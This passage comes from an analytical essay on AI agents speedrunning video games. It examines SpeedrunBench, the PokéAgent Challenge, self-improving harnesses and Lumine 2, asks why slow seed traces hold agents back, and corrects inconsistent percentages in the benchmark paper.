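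Because of the 21-frame timer, savings in any level but the last normally come in multiples of 21, so the three frames most likely came from 8-4, from avoiding lag, or from the beginning or end of the file. Fujinuma and colleagues give only the total and don't describe what changed. Local optimisation seems the most likely explanation, though trimming is possible, and neither would be a new strategy.

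The result would not count as an improvement to the record under TASVideos' rules. It is slower than known runs and leaves out techniques that have been public for years, such as klmz's use of the flagpole glitch. This is also a little evidence about recall, since the model may well have read about these techniques but didn't manage to use them to produce a much faster trace.

The 26-frame result is harder to classify, because a person had already pointed out where there was time to save. Both traces came from the user files on TASVideos, and both were glitchless. BlackWinnerYoshi uploaded one of 18,532 frames in 2023, and DJ Incendration uploaded one of 18,396 frames in 2024. The second came with a note that 8-4 could still be improved, particularly in its second room, "but I have no idea how that's done".

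A gain of 26 frames could come from one earlier tick plus five frames in 8-4, or from 8-4 alone. The merged run may have taken a better 8-4 from the other file. That would clearly be recombination, since only the arrangement of existing segments would be new. If the experiment only merged files, it can't have introduced a new mechanic.

It is also unclear whether the merged run is the fastest glitchless run. HappyLee's record uses glitches, so it belongs to a different category, and the publication history lists no current glitchless run. The lengths of the user files aren't reliable run times either, because some files continue well past the last useful input. One of flamexx's files is 18,392 frames long, but its stated live time of 4:54.099 corresponds to only about 17,872 frames from power-on. To call the merged run a record, someone would have to time it against the fastest other glitchless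 run, live or tool-assisted, using the same start and end points.

Fujinuma and colleagues think the two results suggest that starting from several good traces could help agents improve them further. That is plausible, since people have made progress this way since at least 2004. But the savings of 26 frames and three frames came from different starting runs, with different amounts of time left to save, so the comparison doesn't show how much merging helped. A better test would start from HappyLee's file, or from the best TAS that follows the live rules. Saving even one frame in actual play would then produce a run faster than any known in its category, and it would be worth finding out how the agent did it.

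## Finishing a game and finishing it fast

The savings of three and 26 frames came from editing files, where a failed attempt uses up only a turn. In live play, the agent can't undo its moves. If it walks into the wrong house, the steps in and out stay in the run.

### One cycle of live play

A live agent works in a loop. Suppose it is playing *Pokémon Emerald* and has to walk from one town to the next. One pass through the loop goes roughly like this:

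1. The harness captures the screen. It may also read the game's memory and add facts as text, such as the character's position, the health of each Pokémon, or which tiles the character can walk on.
2. The harness adds the current goal, the agent's notes and a record of recent turns, and sends all of it to the model.
3. The model decides what to do. It answers with button presses or with a request such as "walk to tile (14, 3)", which an ordinary pathfinding program turns into button presses.
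4. The emulator carries out the presses, and the harness captures the new screen.
5. The model checks whether the move worked. If it learned something useful, for instance that a ledge blocks the way north, it can save a note. The harness also condenses older turns into a summary, because the full history would soon be too long for the model to read.

Reaching the first gym badge takes hundreds or thousands of passes through the loop. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) compared six such systems and found that they differ at nearly every stage of it. Their developers also count different things, because "steps", "actions" and "turns" have no shared definition.

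The biggest difference for speedrunning is what the game does while the model is thinking. If the game keeps running, a run with N decisions takes roughly

T ≈ N × (t_think + t_act)

where t_think is the average time the model needs for a decision and t_act is the average time the game needs to carry it out. If the harness freezes the game between decisions, t_think drops out of the game's clock, and the model can deliberate for an hour without losing a frame.

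### Where the time goes

Top human runners lose an occasional frame to an imprecise button press, while agents lose minutes or hours, mostly for reasons other than imprecise input.

Agents can lose time by misreading the screen. When Claude Opus 4.5 played *Pokémon Red*, it spent just over 50,000 steps in a single office building, compared with about 29,000 for the whole game up to that point. It needed a key card on the floor, which it kept overlooking or mistaking for a character. Its successor, Opus 4.6, got stuck for months on puzzles that require pushing boulders onto floor switches. It could often tell that the switch was an unusual tile but tended to dismiss it as decoration, so vision alone doesn't seem to explain the failure.

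*LiveCraft* (2026), a test of agents in real-time open worlds, includes an experiment that separates seeing from acting. The experimenters stopped the clock between turns and replaced keyboard and mouse control with simpler commands. When agents saw screenshots, three of the four systems gained only 0.2 to 8.8 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 lost 5.8. When agents received a text description instead, the same changes added 42.4 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 48.0 for GPT-6-astra, though the weakest system, GLM-5.3-flash, gained almost nothing with either kind of input. Easier controls help little if an agent can't tell where things are, so a harness that reads the game's memory removes a large part of the problem.

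Agents also forget. Opus 4.6 once saved a description of a floor switch, which helped it with later puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its memory. False notes can be worse than missing ones. Karten and colleagues report that Claude models could follow false information for a long time once it entered their context. Gemini models switched back and forth between conflicting goals, while GPT models stuck to a poor plan for hours or even days.

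Agents also lose time by being cautious. In the run where Claude finally finished *Pokémon Red*, it made a detour to get a move that lights up a dark cave, although its harness already marked the walkable tiles there. Penalising slowness may not fix this. One team in the PokéAgent Challenge, described below, trained an agent with a penalty for every step and found that it retreated to safe behaviour and stopped making progress.

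### Live runs to the first badge

Fujinuma and colleagues report these results for SpeedrunBench's live *Pokémon* task:

| Player | Frames | Game time at 60 frames per second | Multiple of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human record | about 40,435 | 11 minutes | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 44 minutes | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 283,474 | 79 minutes | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 133 minutes | 11.8 |
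| Kimi K3 | did not finish | – | – |

Kimi K3 stalled around the point where the player receives the Pokédex, early in the game. The other three models would tie if judged only on completion, but Grok 4.6 took three times as long as Claude Opus 5.

The record comes from a glitchless run, so not knowing a glitch can't explain why the agents are slower. Claude Opus 5 took 33 minutes longer than the 11 minutes a person needs, and it could have saved most of that extra time by playing the ordinary game more directly. These results provide very little evidence about whether an agent could invent a new strategy, because the agents are still far from carrying out the known ones well.

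It's less clear how much of the gap comes from thinking time. In the paper's formal definition, the game advances only when it receives an input, so thinking should add no frames. But Fujinuma and colleagues also describe the agent as choosing its inputs "while the game runs". If the game did keep running while the agent thought, some of the extra frames came from slow answers.

The order of the three models is also uncertain, since the paper gives only one time for each. In the PokéAgent Challenge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes to finish the same task with the same harness. That range is wider than the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Luck is much less likely to explain the gap between the models and the human record, because even the fastest model took four times as long.

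The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage in one respect, because a record holder has usually practised the route many times, while a live agent has to find its way, learn from its mistakes and set a time in the same run.

### The PokéAgent Challenge

Karten and colleagues ran the PokéAgent Challenge at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. In its speedrunning track, agents played *Pokémon Emerald* until they beat the first gym leader, passing 15 milestones on the way. The fastest agent to reach all 15 won. The game kept running while agents chose their next action. The organisers gave them the screen image and a few facts in text, such as the health and level of their Pokémon, but left out items, moving obstacles and the state of puzzles.

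Twenty-two teams made valid submissions, and six of them finished. The organisers also timed people and used their own harness to run several models.

| Player | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | – | 18 min |
| Heatz (1st) | Scripts written by a language model, then reinforcement learning | 40 min 13 s |
| Hamburg PokéRunners (2nd) | Reinforcement learning | 1 h 14 min 43 s |
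| Average human player | – | 1 h 22 min 5 s |
| Anthonys (3rd) | Language model in a harness | 1 h 29 min 17 s |
| Deepest (5th) | Language model in a harness | 2 h 4 min 29 s |
| Organisers' best baseline | Gemini 3 Flash in a harness | about 2 h 24 min on average |

The two fastest entries used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. No entry that relied on a language model to make its decisions during the run beat the average person.

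In the winning method, a language model did a lot of the work but did not play the final run. The model first split the route into small goals and wrote a test for each one, so that a program could check whether the agent had reached it. It then wrote a script to reach each goal. When a script failed, the model read a short log of what had happened and rewrote either the script or the goal. Some scripts searched the local map for a short path, and some used a small vision model to identify what was on the screen.

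Once the scripts worked reliably, Heatz trained neural networks to imitate them and then improved the networks by reinforcement learning. At the start of this stage, the program still took the script's action 10% of the time, and Heatz gradually lowered that to zero. The resulting networks played faster than the scripts and found improvements that nobody had programmed: shorter routes, quicker menu handling, and ways to avoid unnecessary trainer battles.

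Skipping a battle changes the key events of a run, so by the definition in the previous section this was a new strategy for the agent. It was hardly new to people, since avoiding optional fights is one of the first things a speedrunner learns. But the system started with a slow, working route and found a better one by itself through reinforcement learning. The language model helped it reach the goal at all, which is very hard by trial and error alone when rewards are rare.

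Deepest used the fewest steps of any finisher, 649 to Heatz's 1,608. Dividing the times by the steps gives about 11.5 seconds per step for Deepest and 1.5 for Heatz, so Deepest lost because each decision took so long. (A step can contain several button presses, so the lower count doesn't prove that Deepest took a better route.)

### What the harness contributed

Without a harness, the models in the PokéAgent Challenge made essentially no progress. They wandered, repeated actions that had already failed, or got stuck in conversations. General coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI did better but tended to lose track of how far they had got. The organisers' harness gave the same kinds of models a route planner, a pathfinder, a long-term memory and separate helpers for battles and gym puzzles. Another helper checked whether the agent had completed each goal before it moved on.

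The agent sometimes did worse when the organisers let it look things up in a wiki, because it found contradictory advice or followed instructions for a different version of the game.

The teams' harnesses also gave their models different amounts of information. Anthonys read the walkable tiles from the game's memory, while Deepest planned paths using only tiles it had already seen. Deepest also had a guidebook that listed where to go for each milestone and which starting Pokémon to choose, along with pictures of buildings that are hard to tell apart. Using a guidebook is a reasonable way to speedrun, and people do it too, but it means that a person, not the agent, chose part of the route.

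By 2026, models seem to have needed less of this help. Three models reached the first badge in SpeedrunBench using its harness, Opencode, which is the same kind of tool as the coding agents that struggled in the PokéAgent Challenge. The two tests used different games and probably measured time differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Harnesses that improve during play

People had written and tuned most of these harnesses by hand. Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Harness*, had the agent do it instead. The agent starts with little more than a way to see the game and press buttons. As it plays, it alternates between acting and rewriting four parts of its own harness:

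- its instructions, including its current plan and known mistakes
- its memory, which holds facts and possible rules
- its skills, which are short programs it can run again
- its sub-agents, which handle particular jobs such as battles

A separate call to the model, called the Refiner, regularly rereads what happened and corrects all four. The game never restarts, so the agent has to learn from its mistakes within the same run. In one *Pokémon Emerald* demonstration, the agent lost to a rival, recorded the defeat, and switched to training its whole team.

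On *Pokémon Red* and *Emerald*, this method needed far fewer button presses than a minimal harness and closed more than half of the gap between that harness and one that experts had built by hand. Stronger models gained more from it. But the method also needs extra model calls to rewrite the harness, and these would use up time if the game kept running.

A follow-up post by Karten, also titled *Continual Harness*, tests the method on games the model can't have read about. The games come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games with no stated rules or goals. On the 25 public games, the method scored 20.54%, while another self-improving harness, Hermes, scored 8.25% with the same model. Hermes completed more levels, 70 to 64, but scored lower because it used 15.3 times as many actions as the human baseline on the levels it completed, compared with 1.48 times for Continual Harness.

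This difference is much like the one between finishing *Pokémon* and speedrunning it, and here the explanation is fairly clear. Sixty-two percent of Continual Harness's actions came from skills it had saved earlier. It typically explored for the first few levels of a game, worked out a routine, and then reused it. Hermes also wrote useful programs, but it rarely saved them and often had to write them again. Speedrunners benefit from practice in a similar way, although a single live run leaves little time to use what they have learned.

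### How quickly completion has moved

In early 2025, language models struggled to finish a *Pokémon* game at all. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how an independent developer, Joel Zhang, set up Gemini 2.5 Pro to play *Pokémon Blue*. The model finished the game on May 2, 2025, after 813 hours, during which Zhang kept changing the harness to get around difficulties. A second run, with the harness finalized beforehand, took 406.5 hours.

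The complete human run that supplies SpeedrunBench's *Pokémon* record took 1 hour 43 minutes, so the faster Gemini run was about 237 times as long. Gemini spent much of that time thinking while the harness froze the game between actions. The faster run took half as long as the one before it, but this isn't a clean measure of progress because both the harness and the model version had changed.

By early 2026, various models had finished Pokémon *Red*, *Blue*, *Crystal* and *Emerald*. Claude took longer, partly because its harness gave it less help. Opus 4.7 finished *Red* in May 2026, more than a year after the first attempts. It could see the floor switches that had stopped Opus 4.6, and its harness had gained tools for zooming in and storing screenshots. It also took fewer steps than earlier versions, but the new harness let it press more buttons in each step, so we can't tell from the step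 counts how much faster it had become.

Lumine 2, released in December 2026, plays modern big-budget games in real time, using only the screen image and a keyboard and mouse. It runs on a single consumer graphics card, which it shares with the game. Zou (2026) reports that it finished the main story of *Cyberpunk 2077* in 23.7 hours and *Marvel's Spider-Man 2* in about 23.

Lumine 2 is a different kind of agent from those in SpeedrunBench. It uses a fairly small model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, according to *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). Its developers then trained it on more than 10,000 hours of play from 134 games. Zou finds that controlling the character is no longer the main difficulty. The recurring failures involve memory and learning from what has just happened, problems that also limit the *Pokémon* agents.

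### The average player isn't trying to be fast

Faisal notes that Lumine 2 finished *Cyberpunk 2077* faster than the average player, who takes about 27.3 hours according to HowLongToBeat, a site where players report their completion times. This is impressive for an agent that plays from the picture alone, but it is very weak evidence of speedrunning ability.

Most of the people whose times make up that average were playing for fun. They stopped to look around, listened to the dialogue and tried things that didn't work. An agent that heads straight for the next objective can beat them without doing anything clever. An older copy of the site's *Cyberpunk 2077* page also gives a median of 24 hours 29 minutes for the main story, only 47 minutes slower than Lumine 2. The figure for players who rushed is 17 hours 39 minutes, about six hours faster than Lumine 2. The site's times are self-reported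 by ordinary players, not taken from competitive runs.

The PokéAgent Challenge includes times for both an average player and a top speedrunner on the same task. The average player took more than four and a half times as long as the speedrunner. Hamburg's agent beat the average player by seven minutes but was still nearly an hour slower than the speedrunner. Heatz's agent was twice as fast as the average player but took 2.2 times as long as the speedrunner.

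### Togelius's doubts

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University who has worked on game-playing AI for many years, thinks language models are generally poor at video games. He particularly doubts that they can learn a game they haven't seen before. *Pokémon* is a weak test of this because the models' training data includes so much about it.

Some of the 2026 evidence supports his view. The *LiveCraft* results show that strong recent models still have trouble working out what is on the screen. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard at the end of June, scored only 1.5%. Continual Harness did much better on the public games, but it needed software designed for learning during play and still fell far short of a full score.

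Lumine 2 is the best evidence against him. It finished *Phantom Liberty*, an expansion to *Cyberpunk 2077* that was not in its training data, and made hours of progress in unfamiliar games such as *Honkai: Star Rail*. The expansion isn't a very demanding test, since it shares its controls and most of its rules with the base game, which Lumine 2 had trained on. The unfamiliar games are more convincing, although hours of progress can leave most of a long role-playing game unplayed.

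Language-model agents can now finish some video games. Togelius's doubt about their ability to learn an unfamiliar game still has some merit, and it matters for speedrunning because a runner has to understand a game far better than someone who only wants to finish it. In the live results so far, even the fastest agents take more than twice as long as a good human runner to reach the first badge of a game that people have been playing for decades.

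## Improving a given route and finding one's own

In SpeedrunBench's two editing settings, the agent can undo its mistakes. It works only with the list of inputs, so it doesn't have to read screenshots. Kimi K3, which got no further than the Pokédex in live play, can therefore compete with the other models in these settings.

### One turn of the editing loop

The formal set-up is the one from the introduction, in which the inputs and a fixed starting state s₀ determine the whole run. On each turn, the agent submits a whole trace τ = (a₁, …, aₙ). The harness replays it from s₀ and returns one of two verdicts:

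V(τ) = (yes, T) if the run reaches the goal, where T is the frame on which it gets there

V(τ) = (no, p) if it doesn't, where p is the furthest progress it made

Fujinuma and colleagues based the loop on autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's program for letting a language model run experiments by itself. On each turn, the agent starts from its fastest working trace and a record of what it has already tried, makes a change, submits the result and reads the verdict. In the standard version, it gets only one verdict per turn and has no scorer, a tool for testing several versions before submitting one.

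Suppose an agent is working on the invented level from the introduction, and its seed is the clumsy first try. This 130-frame trace consists of Right for 60 frames into the wall, Left for 15, then Right for 55 with a jump at the start. On turn 1, the agent deletes the 15 frames of Left, which look like a waste. The character tries to jump while pressed against the wall, and the verdict is (no, 60). On turn 2, the agent puts ten of those frames back. The character takes off from step 50, clears the wall, and reaches the exit with a verdict of (yes, 120), so the agent keeps this trace.

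If the character walks left for l frames, the whole run takes 100 + 2l frames. Once the character reaches the wall, it must walk left for at least ten frames before it can jump. The agent therefore can't get below 120 frames unless it stops the character before the wall, and the verdict (yes, 120) doesn't indicate this.

An agent without a seed might begin by holding Right for 100 frames. The verdict, (no, 60), shows roughly where the obstacle is. The agent then tries jumping at different points before step 60 and may well find the clean 100-frame run within a few turns. It would then have a faster run despite starting with less. Something similar happened in the real games.

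### A slow seed can be worse than none

Fujinuma and colleagues took a 9,498-frame seed for *SuperTux* from GPT-5.6-sol's live run and used a person's 6,017-frame run for *Super Mario Land*. They chose slow seeds to leave the agents room to improve. The table shows the fastest run each model found in 200 turns.

| Game | Model | Frames from scratch | Frames from the seed | Seeded time ÷ scratch time |
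|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SuperTux* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,918 | 9,428 | 4.9 |
| *SuperTux* | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1,951 | 9,094 | 4.7 |
| *SuperTux* | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,980 | 9,123 | 4.6 |
| *SuperTux* | GLM 5.3 | 2,087 | 8,412 | 4.0 |
| *SuperTux* | Kimi K3 | 2,432 | 9,280 | 3.8 |
| *SuperTux* | GLM 5.2 | did not finish | 8,887 | – |
| *Super Mario Land* | Claude Opus 5 | 2,835 | 5,385 | 1.9 |
| *Super Mario Land* | GPT-5.6-sol | 3,271 | 5,896 | 1.8 |
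| *Super Mario Land* | Grok 4.6 | 3,417 | 5,730 | 1.7 |
| *Super Mario Land* | GLM 5.3 | 4,113 | 5,534 | 1.3 |

In *SuperTux*, the best seeded run took more than three times as long as the worst successful run from scratch. Even the best of the seeded agents, GLM 5.3, removed only 11% of the seed. (Fujinuma and colleagues put all seven seeded runs between 8,412 and 9,428 frames. In a caption, however, they list Inkling-Small among the models that never beat the seed, which would put it at 9,498.)

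The gap is smaller in *Super Mario Land*, but it is in the same direction for all four models that finished from scratch. The fastest seeded run took 5,145 frames and came from a model that isn't one of those four. Three models didn't improve on the seed.

The models that are best at improving a given route don't seem to be the best at finding their own. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the fastest *SuperTux* run from scratch but the slowest seeded run in the table, while GLM 5.3 had the fastest seeded run and came fourth of five from scratch. Each model had only one run per setting, so some of the difference in rankings could be luck.

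A seed is still useful because it guarantees a finished run. GLM 5.2 reached the end of the *SuperTux* level only when it had the seed. The comparison between the settings covers only models that could finish without a seed, so it can't show that a weak model would do better without one.

To finish in 1,918 frames, the agent had to work out when to jump and what to avoid without seeing the level, whose route is probably much less familiar to it than a Mario level's. That is real route-finding, but a side-scrolling level has only one general direction, and many players have finished this one. Fujinuma and colleagues illustrate an advanced *SuperTux* technique that record holders need but ordinary players don't. They don't report whether any agent found it, so the frame counts alone can't show whether the agents did more than run and jump cleanly.

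### Longer games

In *Pokémon*, the agents started from Claude Opus 5's live run of 160,021 frames, which takes about 44 minutes, compared with 11 minutes for the human record. Every model found at least one faster trace, but none shortened the run by more than 1%, or about 27 seconds.

An earlier version of this experiment had a different result. In a September 2026 draft, Fujinuma and colleagues reported that Kimi K3 had cut the same seed by 24.4%, to about 121,000 frames. The seed contained two blackouts, one in Viridian Forest and one in the gym. A blackout happens when all of the player's Pokémon faint and the game sends the player back to an earlier place. Around turn 90, Kimi K3 found a way to avoid the gym blackout, which accounted for most of its gain.

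Cutting the lost battle changed what happened in the run, which is a much better kind of edit than trimming menus. It is also difficult in *Pokémon*, because the cut changes the random numbers and the inputs that used to win later battles may no longer work. The October version omits this result without explaining why. Perhaps the run failed a later check or a repeat went worse. Either way, the draft suggests that the seed left room for a large saving that almost every model missed.

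In *SuperTuxKart*, the seed was a 168-second lap by a bot, and every model ended between 165 and 168 seconds. In *Civilization I*, where the agents had 100 turns instead of 200, no model reduced the number of frames needed to reach turn 10 of the game, and Inkling-Small didn't reach turn 10.

### The shortcut in Mario Kart 64

The *Mario Kart 64* task is the clearest test of strategy among these games. The human record on Wario Stadium depends on a shortcut that skips most of the track, and no model used it. No model finished the race from scratch, so all the results come from seeded runs, in which the kart always follows the ordinary route.

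The record comes from a run in a category called "skips" and uses a publicly known shortcut, so doing better did not require discovering anything. A model that knew the shortcut and could carry it out would have gained far more than by taking corners more tightly. In the September draft, Fujinuma and colleagues described the racing games as continuous optimisation rather than a search for separate route improvements. That is wrong for *Mario Kart 64*, where the most valuable improvement by far is a different route.

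The loop makes such an improvement hard to find. A slightly tighter corner saves a few frames straight away, and the verdict shows the gain. A slightly inaccurate attempt at the shortcut puts the kart into a wall, and the race may never finish. If the harness measures progress by distance round the track, a near miss scores no better than a hopeless attempt. The agent would have to keep trying for many turns without apparent progress and without seeing the screen.

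Missing the shortcut doesn't prove that the models lack the idea of taking one. They may not have known this one existed, may not have thought it was allowed, or may have tried it and failed. The submitted traces could settle this fairly easily, because a model that keeps turning its kart off the track at the same place is probably trying a shortcut.

### Why does the seed have such a hold?

Giving agents a seed made their *SuperTux* results four to five times worse, even though a seeded agent can ignore the example and do anything it could do from scratch. Seeded agents had the same number of turns and got the same kind of verdict, so they must have used their turns badly.

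Fujinuma and colleagues think the agents optimise locally around the trace they receive and inherit its route. This describes the behaviour well, and imitation is the most natural explanation for it. Language models tend to continue in the style of their input, and a working trace looks like a solution that needs polishing. The loop may also encourage this, because the agent starts each turn from its best trace so far and proposes an edit, so it may never consider writing a new one. An agent working from scratch goes through the same loop once it has a working trace, but its trace is short at that point.

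Another possible reason is that an edit can break a working trace. Everything after the edit happens at a different time or place, so later jumps may fail. If 20 obstacles follow the edit and the character still gets past each one 90% of the time, the whole run succeeds only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Small edits near the end are much safer than a big cut near the beginning.

But this risk is a poor reason to stay with the seed for all 200 turns. The agent keeps its best trace, so it loses only one turn when an edit fails. If a bold edit has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, an agent that tries one on every turn has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Caution could explain some lost time, but it can't easily explain why no seeded agent in *SuperTux* got below 8,412 frames when five models could write a run of under 2,500 frames themselves.

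**One verdict per turn** is also very little feedback. This can't explain the gap alone, since agents working from scratch get only one verdict too. It probably hurts more when the trace is long, because a 9,498-frame trace has more places to edit and more that can go wrong after each edit. When Fujinuma and colleagues let agents test many versions within a turn, the agents escaped the same *SuperTux* seed. That fits this explanation, but extra tests would also make bold edits less risky and help the agent find out where its time goes.

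There is a fourth possibility, which I think is at least as plausible as the other three. 

The agents may not know where the seed wastes time. Five models needed between 1,918 and 2,432 frames for a *SuperTux* run of their own, so roughly three-quarters of the seed must be waste. In a chart in the September draft, Fujinuma and colleagues note that a *SuperTux* seed contained 13 deaths. A person watching such a run would see at once that the failed lives should be cut. An agent that sees only button presses can't tell a death from a jump, and when its trace succeeds, it learns only the total time. An agent whose own attempt fails learns how far it got, which is often more useful.

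Evidence from outside games counts somewhat against the idea that models can't move beyond a working starting point. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs in which 18 models tried to train a small language model more efficiently. The best model, Claude Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap that the leaderboard measures, and Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6%. This task is only an analogy for speedrunning a video game, and the agents worked for days with code they could read and experiments they could run.

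### An experiment to separate the explanations

The easiest test is to measure, for each turn in the existing runs, how much of the submitted trace came from the seed. If the agents never submitted a fresh trace, they were imitating or following the loop's instructions. If they tried several, failed and went back to small edits, the risk of failure better explains their behavior.

A proper experiment would use the same model, level and seed each time and change one thing about the setting:

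| Change | A large improvement would point to |
|---|---|
| Tell the agent that the seed is very slow, give it the record time, and invite it to start again | Imitation |
| Cut the seed into pieces, each with its own saved starting state, so that an edit can't break later pieces | The risk of breaking a working trace |
| Allow several verdicts per turn, with no extra detail in them | Too few verdicts |
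| Mark each death and long pause in the seed | Not knowing where the time goes |

Cutting the seed into pieces would also reveal which pieces are slow, so both that version and its control should include the length of each piece. Each version would need perhaps ten runs, because the results from scratch vary a lot. A seed with the deaths already removed would also help. If agents don't shorten that seed any further, they are probably sticking to whatever they receive, and the deaths aren't the main problem.

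### How far are the agents from the records?

Fujinuma and colleagues express each result as a percentage of the human record, so a figure above 100% is slower than the record. Two of these percentages don't match the times the paper cites.

The paper reports that the best *SuperTux* run from scratch took 118% of the record time. That run lasted 1,918 frames and the record is 26.98 seconds, so the figure is correct if the game runs at 60 frames per second. Elsewhere, the paper describes a run of 1,847 frames as within 7% of the record and about two seconds slower, which is true only at 64 frames per second. At that rate, the record is about 1,727 frames, and the best run from scratch took 111% of the record time.

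The *SuperTuxKart* problem is bigger. Fujinuma and colleagues report times of 165 to 168 seconds as 256% to 261% of the record, which implies a record of about 64 seconds. The run they cite took 2:09.220, or 129.22 seconds, almost exactly twice that. Perhaps that run covers two laps and they halved its time. If the agents' times also cover two laps, the correct figures are 128% to 130%. They call the seed a lap, which supports the higher percentages, but a bot would be remarkably slow if it needed 168 seconds for a lap that a person drives in 65.

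| Game | Best result without a scorer | Stated percentage | Percentage from the cited record |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SuperTux* | 1,918 frames | 118% | 111% |
| *Super Mario Land* | 2,835 frames | – | 126% |
| *SuperTuxKart* | about 165 seconds | 256% | 128% or 256% |
| *Pokémon* | about 160,000 frames | near 395% | near 395% |

The *Super Mario Land* percentage uses the 37.6 seconds that the September draft gives for level 1-1.

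These corrections affect the benchmark's main result, that the best agent takes on average more than twice as long as the human record. The average presumably covers the five games for which Fujinuma and colleagues cite human records, which are the four in the table and *Mario Kart 64*. If the lower *SuperTuxKart* figure is right, every model's average falls by about 26 percentage points, which could bring the best one below twice the record. The *SuperTux* correction lowers the averages by only one or two points.

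The average also depends heavily on the seeds. Each model's score in a game is the better of its two editing results, and a model that never beats its seed gets the seed's score. In *Pokémon* and *SuperTuxKart*, all the models finished within 2% of the seed, so those scores mostly measure how well Claude Opus 5 played live and how well a bot drove. By the paper's percentages, a model that equalled the human record in the other three games would still average about 190%. A faster *Pokémon* seed would make every model's average much better without any improvement in the models. The results for single games are therefore more informative than the average.

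The human record isn't the limit in *SuperTux* either. In *TAS*, Servalot presents a tool-assisted run of the game's Antarctica category by OscillatingOcelots. The run took about 80 hours to make and finishes in 15:05.100, which is 47.2 seconds (about 5%) faster than the live record. If the same percentage could be saved on the benchmark's level, a good tool-assisted run would take about 1,640 frames and the best agent would be 17% behind it. This is a guess, since part of the saving in the Antarctica run comes from moving around the map between levels.

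### Single runs and newer models

Most of these results come from one run per model, and comparing them with the September draft gives an idea of how much a second run might differ. In that draft, GLM 5.2 finished the *SuperTux* level from scratch in 2,405 frames and Gemini 3.7 Flash failed. In October, GLM 5.2 failed and Gemini 3.7 Flash finished. GLM 5.3's time rose from 1,845 frames to 2,087, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 1,844 to 1,918.

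The set-up may have changed as well. According to the draft, the agent learned only that a trace had failed, while according to the October version it also learned how far the trace got. Either way, small differences between models mean very little. In *SuperTux*, the difference between the settings is far larger than this variation. In both versions, every model that finished the level from scratch was at least three times as fast as with the seed. The smaller gap in *Super Mario Land* is less certain.

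Fujinuma and colleagues used models from the summer of 2026, and laboratories have since released stronger ones. The newer models might well be better at throwing away a bad seed, but nobody seems to have published their SpeedrunBench scores yet.

The nearest recent evidence comes from a different kind of game, *StarCraft: Brood War*. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, one hour to write a program that plays it. GPT-6 Astra did best, but its programs won only 7% of their games against three of the strongest programs written by people. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents available. This doesn't prove that practice caused the higher scores, because better models may choose to practise more. But it fits the *SuperTux* results,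 in which the same models escaped the slow seed once they could test their ideas many times per turn.

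## How much is strategy and how much is repeated trying

An agent can shorten a run because it understands the game, or because it tests so many changes that one happens to work. The finished trace looks the same either way. In the invented level from the introduction, the fastest run holds Right for 80 frames and presses Jump on frame 60, when the character reaches the wall. An agent that read the level's code might notice the bug and work out which frame to jump on. A program that has no information about walls could hold Right, try a single Jump on frame 1, then frame 2, and so on, and find the same run on its 60th attempt.

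To some extent, good ideas and extra attempts can replace each other. If a fraction p of an agent's proposals would work, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in B replays is

1 − (1 − p)^B

Suppose each replay tests one proposal, and one proposal in 10,000 works. An agent with 200 replays has a 2% chance of finding one that works, and an agent with 40,000 has a 98% chance. If better ideas raised the success rate to one in 50, the agent with 200 replays would also have a 98% chance. So a better result from more replays doesn't show that the agent had better ideas.

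Blind trying quickly requires too many tests. A program that presses Jump on two of 100 frames has 4,950 combinations to test, but if it can choose whether to press Jump on each frame, it has about 10^30. Somebody has to decide which candidates are worth testing, so most discoveries mix reasoning with trying.

In one game on TASVideos, players already knew that a warp from planet 1 to planet 8 would save several minutes, but it was extremely unlikely to happen. A runner called ktwo thought manual trial and error had too little chance of success to be worth attempting, and turned to Jaffar, a search program written by eien86, to do the repeated trying.

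A person can also improve on a bot's run. In another TASVideos run, which aimed for a high score, a bot had reached about 750,000 points. WarHippy noticed that its play went wrong at around 3:17 and rebuilt the rest by hand, raising the final score to 772,900. It is hard to say how much of that run was strategy.

### The scorer experiment

Fujinuma and colleagues also ran SpeedrunBench's seeded setting with a scorer, which let the agent replay up to 200 of its own candidates before each submission. The models, the slow seeds and the 200 turns stayed the same. The table also includes the same models' results from scratch without a scorer, where available.

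| Game | Model | Seed, no scorer | From scratch, no scorer | Seed, with scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SuperTux* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9,428 | 1,918 | 1,847 |
| *SuperTux* | Kimi K3 | 9,280 | 2,432 | 1,930 |
| *SuperTux* | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9,123 | 1,980 | 2,009 |
| *SuperTux* | GLM 5.2 | 8,887 | did not finish | 2,228 |
| *Super Mario Land* | GLM 5.2 | 5,643 | – | 2,314 |

With the scorer, all four models moved beyond the *SuperTux* seed and finished in a quarter to a fifth of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within 7% of the human record, and Kimi K3 within about 12%. On *Super Mario Land*, GLM 5.2 came within 3% of the human record, or about one second.

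These are large improvements, but on *SuperTux* the scorer mostly made up for the harm done by the slow seed, and most of the gain was available without a scorer. Starting from scratch with one verdict per turn, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got to 1,918 frames, which is 99% of the way from 9,428 to the 1,847 it reached with the seed and scorer. In the September draft of the paper, its scratch result was 1,844, three frames faster than with the seed and scorer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did slightly worse with the seed and scorer than from scratch without a scorer. Kimi K3 beat its scratch result by about 500 frames, although with one run per setting some of that could be luck.

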